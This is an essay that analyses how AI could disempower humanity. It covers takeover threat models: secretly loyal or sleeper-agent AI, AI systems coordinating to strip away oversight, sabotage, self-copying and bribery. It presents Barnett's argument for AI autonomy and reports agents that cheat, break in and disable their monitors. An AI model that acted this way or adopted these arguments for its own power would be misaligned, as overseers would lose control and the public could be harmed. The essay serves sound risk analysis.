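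AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country rushes to deploy military robots during a crisis. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but give no clear guidance on what to do if the two conflict, so some robots obey illegal orders.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him, and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, and eventually the army might buy robots that passed every test but still took his orders. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Even if the army's robots had no secret loyalty, a few people with sole access to the best AI might be able to hack them or secretly design new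 weapons.

A successful coup would take power from nearly everyone except the people who carried it out, and perhaps from some of them too. A dictator today must keep his generals and police chiefs content, but one with loyal AI systems could replace even his closest allies. Strikes would not bring down a government that needed no workers. A coup in the country with the most advanced AI might also let its leaders dominate the rest of the world.

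As soon as the coup succeeded, these people would be under potential domination and would have lost their say over civilisation. Humanity as a whole would still have its say, in Bales's sense, through the dictator. Whether people could still build decent lives would depend on what he wanted.

Gradual disempowerment could leave power in as few hands as a coup would, even if nobody plotted to seize it. To prevent coups, Forethought recommends checking AI systems for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no one person commands enough of it to stage one. These measures would do little for citizens whose government had slowly stopped needing them.

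### Where does drift end and takeover begin?

The boundary between gradual disempowerment and takeover is hard to draw because, as Bales observes, many AI systems with narrow goals could sometimes act like one ambitious system if they coordinated.

Suppose 1,000 AI systems each manage a company and pursue only this year's profits. Each lobbies to weaken one safety rule that costs its company money. After ten years, almost no rules remain and people have little control over industry. If the systems acted independently, this was gradual disempowerment. If they had agreed to remove human oversight everywhere because it would help them all, it was closer to a takeover, even though none of them planned more than a year ahead. It would fall between the two if each system had copied whatever lobbying worked for the others.

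One way to tell the cases apart is to see what happens when people resist. Suppose a government restores the rules in one industry. If the systems in that industry object but the others ignore it, nobody is seizing power. If all 1,000 work together to defeat the government, they are behaving like a single agent that wants to keep control. Some cases still fall in between, because systems that begin by acting separately could learn to cooperate when people resist them.

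Gradual disempowerment can also lead to a takeover. An AI system that tried to seize power today would have to overcome or deceive the many people who keep armies and power stations running. If AI systems had already replaced those people, a takeover might require little more than refusing to obey orders.

A human coup could lead to an AI takeover in a similar way. Forethought warns in a report that plotters might use AI systems that only pretend to share their aims, and that these systems could later seize power for themselves. This might be easy because most people would oppose the coup, so its leader couldn't ask them to help monitor his AI systems, according to a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post that announced the report.

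One contributor to that discussion imagined a dictator who believes he is in charge, while his AI systems keep him in place because he is useful in dealings with other countries. It is unclear whether to call this a human takeover or an AI takeover. The important question is whether the systems would obey an order that conflicted with their goals. If they wouldn't, they already hold the power, even if he never gives such an order and never finds out.

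Both gradual disempowerment and a human seizure of power can happen without an AI takeover, and either can also lead to one. Even if the result is the same, with people having no say over civilisation, how they lost it affects what could have prevented the loss. AI systems that reliably did what their users wanted would not seize power for themselves, but they could still replace workers and soldiers and make a human coup easier.

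Whether AI systems seized power or people gradually lost it also affects what people would have to overcome to regain it. Systems that had seized power would probably hide their plans and fight any attempt to take it back. After a gradual loss, the systems might shut down as soon as people told them to, but people would still have to agree to give the order and manage without the food, electricity and medicine the systems had been providing.

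## Is human disempowerment always bad, and is it always permanent?

A warlord who loses his weapons has lost power, and most people would be glad of it. Humans lose power when they can do, decide or prevent less than before, but whether that loss is bad is a separate, moral question. Bales mostly sets that question aside, noting only that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from the society losing democratic control of itself.

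Bales calls domination a thick concept, meaning that the word both describes something and judges it, as "cruel" does. Saying that AI systems dominate people implies that their power is illegitimate. Domination is therefore always bad in one respect, though something else may outweigh it, as in Luck's example of an AI system that stops humanity from destroying alien civilisations. Bales's term "disenfranchisement" leaves the moral question more open, because someone could agree that humans had lost their say over most of civilisation and see nothing wrong with that.

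### Falling shares and conquest

Matthew Barnett, who wrote *Consider granting AIs freedom*, complains that people use "human disempowerment" for very different situations. In an April 2024 comment on Dung's argument, he objected that its definition was too vague to set apart a future in which humans receive less than 1% of the world's income but live very well. He made the point again in June 2025, in the discussion under his own post, with a comparison to immigration. When immigrants arrive, natives have a smaller share of their country's votes, wealth and culture, but they may end up better off if the two groups trade. An occupying foreign army also reduces the natives' share of power, but it takes away their freedom too.

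The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris told Barnett that he means something much closer to the conquest. In his scenario, AI systems start by secretly sabotaging an AI company in ways that would be crimes if humans did them. They end up with hard power over humanity, perhaps after buying weapons, bribing people, hacking, or interfering with elections. Many people may die. He does not usually call the immigration case disempowerment. He also thinks it plausible that the people still living after a takeover would be better off on average.

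That possibility is less comforting than it sounds, because an average over survivors leaves out the dead. Suppose 8 billion people have lives worth 5 each. A takeover kills 2 billion of them, and the survivors' lives improve to 6. The survivors are 20% better off. But if we count the dead as having 0, the average for the original 8 billion is

(6 billion × 6) ÷ 8 billion = 4.5

which is lower than before.

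Shlegeris is mainly worried about AI systems that gain power by breaking the law. Barnett objected that an AI system without legal rights can hardly become independent in any other way, just as a 14-year-old who runs away from home to support herself breaks the law even if she hurts nobody. Shlegeris answered that he counts only acts that would be crimes if a human did them. That includes an AI system copying itself out of a company's computers without permission, but not one that somebody released to act on its own starting a consulting business and refusing to hand over its earnings. He admitted that his test still covers some acts that seem close to self-determination, and that this "feels kind of messed up".

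How people lose power does not determine how well they live afterwards. In Barnett's immigration example, power shifts lawfully and everyone gains, while in his conquest example it shifts by force and the natives lose. But the survivors Shlegeris describes might gain from a takeover by force. People could also lose badly without anyone breaking a law, for example if AI systems bought up farmland until food became unaffordable. Shlegeris said that lawful AI systems would still scare him, and that most of his concerns would disappear only if they also never lied. But AI systems that never lied or broke the law could still buy up the farmland.

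### Could a peaceful takeover be good?

Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, argues that some forms of disempowerment would be acceptable or even good. He calls disempowerment peaceful if humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls, perhaps to a very low level, without violence and without AI systems stealing people's wealth or taking away all their rights. Some writers call this a peaceful takeover, but it isn't a takeover by Bales's definition, because no AI system seizes power.

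This could happen simply because the AI systems' wealth grew faster. Suppose humans own 99% of all wealth and AI systems own 1%. Human wealth grows by 3% a year and the AI systems' wealth by 10%. After 70 years, each side owns about half, and humans are nearly eight times as rich as they were. After 140 years, humans are over sixty times as rich as they were at the start but own about 1% of all wealth.

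Barnett compares this to what happened to landowning aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution. As a class, they lost their dominance within a century or two, but many grew richer by investing in the new industries. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, replied that other people caught up with the aristocrats by earning wages, but that AI systems could hardly do the same, because people could make so many copies that wages would fall to the cost of running a copy. Barnett answered that freed slaves also started with almost nothing and gained some independence through paid work, and that regulation might limit the number of AI systems and keep their wages up. If Finnveden is right, humans would probably keep most of the wealth, so peaceful disempowerment of this kind would be unlikely.

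Barnett's moral argument does not depend on humans getting richer. We let children grow up, gain the freedoms of adults and become powerful, and he sees no reason to refuse this to an AI system with a comparable mind just because it is made of silicon. In a related discussion, he imagined robots that behave exactly like humans and feel happiness and pain as we do. If these robots lawfully came to own most of the world's wealth, humans would be disempowered in a technical sense, but he thinks we should be no more worried than if some group of humans had become rich.

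Another participant in that discussion agreed that such robots should be free to get rich, but still found a peaceful takeover alarming. AI systems that had gained control peacefully might decide that humans were using too many resources. They might then lawfully reduce people's rights, and later their numbers, until only a small population remained in something like a nature reserve. Barnett answered that even the humanlike robots might do this, since humans have committed genocide against one another. This means the danger is not unique to AI, but it could still be large.

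The participant also thought that people have a special responsibility for what they create. If an oracle told us that the babies in a certain nursery would one day have enormous influence over the world, we would raise them with unusual care, and we could still give them their freedom when they grew up.

Barnett thinks that laws could protect humans even from much more powerful AI systems. Other people could already easily rob or kill any one of us if they all worked together, yet most of us don't live in fear of this. One critic asked whether chimpanzees could have used a legal system to keep humans out of their habitat. The comparison with chimpanzees seems closer to the relationship between humans and much more powerful AI systems. Laws protect individual humans largely because everyone else is just as weak alone and wants the same protection, while AI systems might not need laws that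 cover humans.

The case for peaceful disempowerment also depends on whether AI systems' lives would have any value. Barnett expects advanced systems to have complex preferences and probably experiences. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is whether beings get what they want. One reader objected that a system might behave intelligently without experiencing anything, in which case its preferences might not matter. Another pointed out that AI systems want what their developers train them to want. This reader expected that if Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, had received legal rights, it would have signed them all over to Anthropic on request.

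### Do humans need to stay in power?

Carlsmith calls the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans an existential catastrophe if they did not intend it, but he does not claim that humans have a right to rule. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be the right thing to do, but that people should choose it deliberately and understand what they are choosing. He fears that they will lose control before they are wise enough to make that choice.

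AI systems that took power might still create a good future. Some people expect this because they think all highly intelligent minds will come to recognise the right values. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad reason, because an AI system built to lose at chess will not start trying to win if it is made more intelligent. He finds it harder to assess whether intelligent systems might learn to cooperate for mutual benefit, but thinks it unwise to rely on this when the systems are much more powerful than humans.

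An invented example shows why it could be worth waiting to find out more. Suppose a civilisation run by humans would be worth 100. One run by AI systems would be worth 300 if they have experiences that matter and 0 if they don't, and the two are equally likely. Handing over power now is worth, on average,

0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150

which is better than never handing it over. But if people first find out whether the systems have such experiences, and hand over power only if they do, the average is

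0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 100 = 200

So waiting is better if the delay loses less than 50. Barnett would probably estimate a large loss, because he thinks faster technological progress would help people alive today enough to justify some risk of violent disempowerment.

People also disagree about whether humanity could consent to losing power. In the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said a sane society would make very sure not to disempower people violently or without their consent. He would accept a substantial risk if people broadly agreed to it. Barnett replied that consent makes little sense for a whole society, and asked whether society had consented to agriculture or the Industrial Revolution.

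Greenblatt then suggested a thought experiment in which 100 randomly chosen English speakers spend several months talking to experts and deciding how much risk to accept in return for faster progress. Barnett guessed that they would let AI development continue at close to its current speed, with somewhat more regulation. He doubted that their decision would change his mind, partly because a few months is too short to master such a complex subject.

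Nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution, as Barnett says, but once people saw what factories did, they could pass laws against child labour and smoke. If a change took away their power to make laws, they could not correct it this way.

In *A new control problem*, Nyholm (2022) argues that the value of control depends on who is controlling what. Self-control is good, perhaps even in itself. Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities includes control over one's environment, such as taking part in politics and owning property. Controlling another adult is usually bad in itself, and slavery is the extreme case. If some AI systems were persons, people would face what he calls a control dilemma, because losing control of these systems might be dangerous and keeping it might be wrong. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons. But he thinks there would still be something distasteful about completely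 controlling a robot that looks and acts like a human, because it would symbolise one person controlling another.

People therefore have more reason to complain about some losses of power than others. A slaveholder loses power when the people he enslaved go free, but nobody has wronged him. If AI systems were persons, humans would have just as little right to complain about losing ownership of them. Humans would have a much stronger complaint if the AI systems then began to run their lives.

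### Just, but still worth avoiding

Bales imagines a civilisation in which humans live alongside AI systems that have most of the control. He thinks this could be just if the AI systems have moral status, meaning their interests matter for their own sake, and if they greatly outnumber humans. In a society of 10 billion humans and 90 billion such systems, with one vote each, humans would have 10% of the votes, and it is hard to see why they should have more.

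But Bales points out that this doesn't mean people should want to create such systems. Similarly, parents owe their child a great deal once it exists, but they may have had no duty to have a child.

It would also be difficult to divide power according to population with beings that can copy themselves. If one system could make a billion copies of itself over a weekend, and each copy had a vote, it could win almost any election. A fair society would have to limit copying or find some other way to divide power.

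Whether people should create such systems depends partly on what kind of civilisation the systems would build, and on how much more good can be done with more resources. If a flourishing galaxy is far better than one flourishing planet, people might do wrong by refusing to create AI systems that would fill the galaxy with good lives. Creating systems that would fill it with something worthless could then be one of the worst possible mistakes. Both conclusions are much weaker if one flourishing planet is nearly as good as a flourishing galaxy.

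### What makes a loss permanent?

Writers on AI risk often call human disempowerment an existential catastrophe. Bales quotes Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers extinction and other events that would "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of intelligent life from Earth for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he counts any new kinds of moral agents that humans create as part of humanity.

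By these definitions, even permanent human disempowerment is not always an existential catastrophe. If AI systems with moral status took power and built a wonderful civilisation, intelligent life from Earth would have fulfilled much of its potential, even if humans never regained control. A temporary loss of power could be an existential catastrophe if it did permanent damage, for example by letting someone start a war that ended civilisation.

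"Potential" is hard to define exactly. If it means the best future still open to us, even a permanent tyranny would leave it intact, because the tyrant could always choose to create a good future. Carlsmith therefore asks how civilisation could realistically develop.

People can lose only some of their power. For example, an AI system might make so many hidden copies of itself that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Carlsmith suggests that people might then reach a compromise with the system, or confine it to one area of life. He doubts that this would last, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons and opportunities to seek more power.

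People might also regain power they had lost. Carlsmith expects that a serious incident could lead to product recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans on some automated systems. Accidents at nuclear power stations similarly helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States.

For a loss to be permanent, it is not enough that recovery is unlikely in any given year. Suppose people have a 2% chance each year of regaining power. The chance that they are still powerless after a century is

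0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

and it keeps falling towards zero. Now suppose the yearly chance starts at 2% but shrinks by a tenth every year, to 1.8%, then 1.62%, and so on. In that case, the chance that people never regain power is about 82%. The first year is the same in both cases, but in the second, recovery keeps getting harder.

Recovery might well get harder after AI systems gained power. A human dictator's death gives people a chance to change the government, but AI systems could keep running indefinitely and pass their goals on to copies. People might also forget how to run farms and power stations without AI, or lose interest in governing themselves.

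Gradual disempowerment could be permanent too. *Position* (2025), a conference paper on the subject, argues that the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible". People might be able to reverse it in theory, but no country could accept the disadvantage of doing so alone, since a government that put humans back in charge might fall behind rivals that did not.

### Lost welfare, lost freedom and a lost future

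Different forms of disempowerment are bad for different reasons. Domination mainly takes away people's freedom, even if the master is kind, though a cruel master would also reduce their welfare.

Incapacitation mainly reduces welfare, because people who can't get food or make friends live badly. But if AI systems keep people comfortable while making every decision for them, those people lose freedom rather than welfare.

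Disenfranchisement can take away humanity's future while leaving welfare and freedom largely intact. For example, people could flourish on Earth while AI systems controlled the rest of the galaxy. Disenfranchisement on Earth would also take away people's freedom to govern themselves, which many value even when someone else governs well.

Losing one's understanding of the world is usually bad because of its consequences. For example, people who can't tell why their hospitals are failing may die. Relying on AI advice can make people worse off if the advice is bad. If the advice is good, people may live better than they would have alone, but those who follow it without thinking have lost some of their freedom to judge for themselves.

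Permanence matters more for some of these losses than for others. A woman who spends twenty years hungry or under a master never gets those years back, even if her grandchildren are free and prosperous. But if humanity lost its say over civilisation for twenty years, the loss would affect very little of a future that could last millions of years, unless someone made an irreversible decision in that time.

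## What would have to be true for a takeover to bring about each form?

Bales ends his paper with ten claims that bear on whether AI systems would disempower humanity. People could lose a great deal of power even if some of the claims were false, and they might keep it even if all ten were true.

Four of the claims are about goals: some AI systems will be goal-driven, meaning they choose actions because those actions promote a goal; some of these systems will have broadly scoped goals; people will not control the goals well enough to make them compatible with human flourishing; and the goals will give the systems a reason to seek power.

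Three more concern the systems' ability to get power. These are that some goal-driven systems will be much more capable than people at the relevant tasks, that such systems will outnumber people, and that people will voluntarily hand them substantial power.

The last three conditions are about the wider context. There must be a Goldilocks zone in which AI systems can rule people and still have a reason to. Force must work better than peaceful cooperation for getting people's labour and removing the threat they pose. And AI systems must seek power-to in situations where getting it takes power away from others.

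### Which claims does each form need?

The table below matches the claims to the forms of disempowerment. Bales does not do this himself, but most of the matches follow from his arguments. "Yes" means that a takeover could not bring about the form unless the claim were true. "Usually" means the same but allows for special cases, and "helps" means only that the claim makes the form more likely. AI systems could cause incapacitation or disenfranchisement either by ruling people or by taking resources, and some claims matter for only one of these routes.

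| Claim | Potential domination | Active domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some AI systems are goal-driven | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some have broadly scoped goals | No | Helps | Usually | Usually |
| People cannot make the goals compatible with human flourishing | Helps | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| The goals give systems a reason to seek power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
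| Some systems are much more capable than people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The systems outnumber people | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| People hand them substantial power | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| There is a Goldilocks zone | No | Yes | If by rule | If by rule |
| Force works better than cooperation | No | Usually | If by rule | If by rule |
| Getting power-to takes power from others | No | No | If by resources | If by resources |

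Potential domination has the fewest requirements. If capable AI systems have a reason to seek power and succeed in gaining it, they can make people do things, however they later choose to use that power. Even good goals might not prevent this, because on Pettit's view a master dominates people even if he treats them kindly.

Active domination also requires a reason to rule people, which is why the Goldilocks zone matters. Force is the most straightforward way to rule, but a system that controlled a country's medicines and electricity might not need it.

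Incapacitation and disenfranchisement usually require AI systems with broadly scoped goals, because a system with a narrow goal needs few resources and little control. Systems with modest goals could still bring about either form if a very large number of them together took enough resources and control, or if seizing civilisation were so easy that even a modest goal might lead a system to do it. Disenfranchisement could also happen if AI systems cared enough about people to let them flourish on Earth but took the rest of the galaxy.

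The capability row doesn't show that some forms require far more capability than others. A system that could overpower one town's police could dominate that town. To take nearly everything people need, or to make every important decision on Earth, AI systems would have to defeat the world's governments and any AI systems still helping them. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting these is speculative.

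It would be a mistake to estimate the risk by multiplying ten probabilities together, because some of the claims belong to alternative routes. Suppose AI systems with broad goals have become powerful enough to do what they like. There is a 50% chance that they are in the Goldilocks zone, a 50% chance that force then works better than cooperation, and a 60% chance that they take resources people need. Multiplying all three gives 15%. But the systems could harm people by ruling them or by taking their resources, so if the chances are independent, the probability of at least one is

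1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = 70%

These numbers are invented, but the same problem would affect any attempt to turn the list into a forecast.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Bales does not say how likely each claim is. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith argues from six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a subjective probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

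| Premise | Credence |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
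| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probability that all six are true is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

The fifth premise is the step from power-seeking to disempowerment. If it were certain, the total would be

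0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.95 ≈ 12.8%

so Carlsmith's doubts about this one step reduce his estimate by 60%.

Carlsmith's fifth premise combines two questions, whether AI systems would succeed in gaining power and whether people would lose theirs as a result. Bales examines the second. Carlsmith's doubts are mainly about the first, since a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from disempowering everyone, and people might respond in time. He says much less about whether AI systems could become very powerful and leave human power intact.

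Carlsmith did not want readers to rely heavily on the figures. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regarded the result as a lower bound, because AI systems could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

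The first two premises look much safer today than they did in 2021, since companies now compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long projects. If we treat both as certain and leave the other credences alone, the total becomes

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%

If the fifth premise were certain too, it would be about 25%. So the step from power-seeking to disempowerment makes a larger difference, in percentage points, as it becomes more certain that someone can build such systems.

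### Making the step true by definition

The philosopher Leonard Dung handles the same step very differently in a 2024 argument with five premises. He argues that by 2100 people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity, that they will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, that some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, and that if it tries, it will succeed.

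Dung accepts that this premise is nearly a tautology. He defines "capable" so that a capable AI would succeed if it tried, just as Magnus Carlsen, if he tried, would beat Dung at chess. The only remaining doubt is whether the AI would finish by 2100. The argument is valid, but the definition makes the first premise harder to defend. Anyone who thinks people could resist very intelligent AI systems should deny that those systems are capable in Dung's sense.

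To support the first premise, Dung points out that humans came to control other mammals because of their superior cognitive abilities. He adds that AI systems could copy themselves, coordinate almost instantly and work without getting tired. He argues that they would try to disempower humanity because doing so would remove a likely source of interference and give them access to enormous resources, usually with little harm to their own goals. He thinks extinction is the most likely result.

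That reasoning depends on more than instrumental convergence. A system that cares only about one minute of stock trading would lose that minute by disempowering humanity. The benefits outweigh the drawbacks for an AI that has a broadly scoped goal and little concern for people, and both conditions are among the claims on Bales's list.

### Would AI systems seek that much power?

Thorstad argues that the usual argument for expecting a takeover needs a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some things, such as power, so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Hardly any human tries to rule the world, so this is a much stronger claim than that power is useful, or even that many agents will seek some of it.

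One common argument for the strong claim is that developers will fail to give AI systems the right goals. Thorstad agrees they will probably fail to some degree, but a small failure may not matter. For example, a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough to matter. A system might give far too little weight to people losing their power, or it might care so much about something else that the amount of it the system could realistically get would outweigh that loss.

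The second kind is closely connected to broadly scoped goals. Say an AI system gives human disempowerment a value of −1,000 and every new prime number a value of 1. If it wants only the next ten primes, it has no reason to disempower anyone. But an AI system that wants as many primes as possible would have a reason to disempower humans if doing so gave it at least 1,001 extra primes.

Researchers have found many cases where AI systems learn the wrong goal. One system learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that today's language models understand what people want much better. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would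 give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Thorstad's example is fairly weak evidence about what an AI system would do. A person can explain exactly why fraud is wrong and still commit it. Dung similarly distinguishes the ability to reason about ethics from the motivation to act on that reasoning. The example does count against the idea that a superintelligence would follow a badly worded instruction because it misunderstood what the speaker meant.

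### What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. For the best-known result, Alex Turner and colleagues compared the states an agent could move to and examined which would be best under different assignments of rewards.

In a simplified version, an agent can move to any of nine states, or to a tenth in which it is shut down for good. It goes to whichever state it values most and stays there. Of all the ways to assign ten different values to these states, one-tenth give shutdown the highest value. In the other nine-tenths, the agent avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind and conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

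*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the conjecture goes well beyond the proof. An agent has power in Turner's sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. The theorem is compatible with an agent that shuts itself down because it values shutdown most. Such an agent would not dominate, incapacitate or disenfranchise anyone.

He also shows that the result depends heavily on how one counts states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of 100 states where the agent does nothing but count sheep. It can move between these states but never leave the network. Dreamland would contain the most valuable state in 100 out of every 109 shuffles, so about 92% of the agents would go there. If real AI systems behaved like this, developers would have an easy way to make them safe. If a sensible agent would instead see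 that the hundred states are much alike, then counting states was already a poor guide to whether it would avoid shutdown.

Another objection is that shuffling values ignores the people who design and train the system. Thorstad imagines being able to help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values among these options would make him a criminal, but that doesn't make him likely to become one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Training does not assign an AI system's values at random either. Tarsney's result represents ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing them at random, so it seems open to a similar reply from anyone who thinks we know something about how developers train AI.

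An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares comes closer to what Bales's last claim requires. In the model, the universe is divided into regions, and an agent can move resources between them. The agent will drain any region it is indifferent to if it can use the resources better elsewhere. If humans live in such a region, they lose what they need. But this conclusion requires the agent to be indifferent as well as the resources to be useful, and whether AI systems would be indifferent to people is one of the main points of dispute.

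Thorstad's criticisms show that the theorems don't prove AI would disempower humanity, but they don't show that it wouldn't. Designers can do better than choosing at random and still choose badly, so we have to look at how the systems they build behave.

### Capability and delegation in 2026

The evidence has changed most on capability. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

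The same model still falls short of a professional on nearly 59% of the projects, but it can far outdo most people on other tasks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Such uneven abilities make a Goldilocks zone more plausible.

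The index is good evidence that capability is rising quickly, but only indirect evidence about how a conflict over power would go, because nobody is trying to stop the agent from finishing its freelance projects. Carlsmith notes that a system that beats the best individual workers might still lose to large organisations with good technology, including AI systems on their side. It would also need ways to act, such as hacking into other computers, secretly acquiring more computing power, or taking control of automated factories.

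Whether goal-driven systems will outnumber people is harder to assess, partly because it isn't clear how to count them. Bales says in a note that it doesn't matter for his purposes whether we count many systems or many copies of one. Copying a system takes much less computing power than training it, and Dung argues that anyone with enough computing power to train a powerful model could probably run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of it. The number of systems therefore depends mostly on how many chips there are.

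It is also hard to tell how much power people are handing over to AI. The polling company Gallup asks US employees how often they use AI at work, but use is a poor measure of delegation. A nurse who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email and an engineer who lets an agent change a power station's software without checking the result would both count as users, but only the engineer has given AI much power. Even a very large number of users would therefore not show that people had handed over the decisions that would matter most in a takeover.

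### What does agents' misbehaviour show about their goals?

AI agents now pursue objectives over many steps, so in an everyday sense some systems are already goal-driven. Developers and outside testers have documented agents that cheat on tasks, enter computer systems without permission and weaken the software that monitors them. These cases are direct evidence that developers do not fully control what their systems try to do. They also show that agents sometimes gain access nobody meant to give them, which is power-seeking on a small scale.

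It does not show that the agents have broadly scoped goals. An agent that must fix a program by the end of the day might disable a monitor that keeps interrupting it just to finish the job, without caring what happens to the monitor or to itself tomorrow. The behaviour is consistent with a broad goal but does not require one. Better evidence of broad goals would be an agent that gave up a reward in its current task to gain an advantage months later, or that kept acquiring resources after finishing everything people had asked for.

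The lack of such evidence is only partly reassuring. Carlsmith calls misbehaviour by weaker systems "warning shots" and expects fewer of them as systems get better at predicting what people will detect. Punishing a system for lying might teach it to tell only lies that nobody will catch. An AI with a long-term goal would have a particularly strong reason to behave well until it could take over. Models are also becoming harder to oversee.

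Warning shots might not be enough even if everyone notices them. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem because many people who could reduce them have reasons not to. Similarly, a company that knows its agents sometimes misbehave may keep selling them because its competitors are still selling theirs.

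We have much less evidence on the claims about context. The documented break-ins show that agents will sometimes take access instead of asking for it, but we can't tell from them whether a far more powerful system would find force better than trade. No AI system has yet been in a position to make that choice in dealing with humanity.

### A forecast and its critics

In a 2024 paper, Bales guessed that AI would not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubted some of the arguments that it would and partly because he expected people to reduce the risk. He also thought we should be sceptical of extreme views about AI progress and of apocalyptic claims unless there is strong evidence for them. He did not argue for these views in the paper and concluded only that the matter was unsettled. His caution about AI's goals is still reasonable, but the capability results of the past year make it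 much harder to dismiss rapid progress as speculation.

Christiano's view in November 2026 was far more alarming. Wells reports that he opened his Hinton Lectures by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) described the message from both Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer the lectures are named after, as chilling.

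Christiano put the risk of takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His three-year figure, near 50%, assumes AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke in the interview as a private citizen.

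If a takeover next year would require such a system, and the two estimates rest on the same assumptions, then Christiano's chance of takeover given superintelligence within the year is about

10% ÷ 33% ≈ 30%

So even in his view, a system that could overthrow the government would probably not do so within that year. The 30% chance that it would depends heavily on its goals. Patel reports that he does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, though he hopes AI systems will help find a solution.

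Thorstad is still sceptical in 2026, and his objections would apply however capable AI becomes. He expects a superintelligence to be good at learning what matters morally, and sees no reason to think it would be so indifferent to people that it would disempower them all. However, he criticises arguments that a takeover is likely without estimating its likelihood himself. Christiano gives estimates, but they are one expert's judgement about something that has never happened. An agent that switches off its monitor to finish a task complicates both views. It probably understands that its developers would object, as Thorstad would expect, but it goes ahead anyway. Yet it may have no goal beyond finishing the task, and the kind of takeover Christiano fears would usually require a system with much broader goals.
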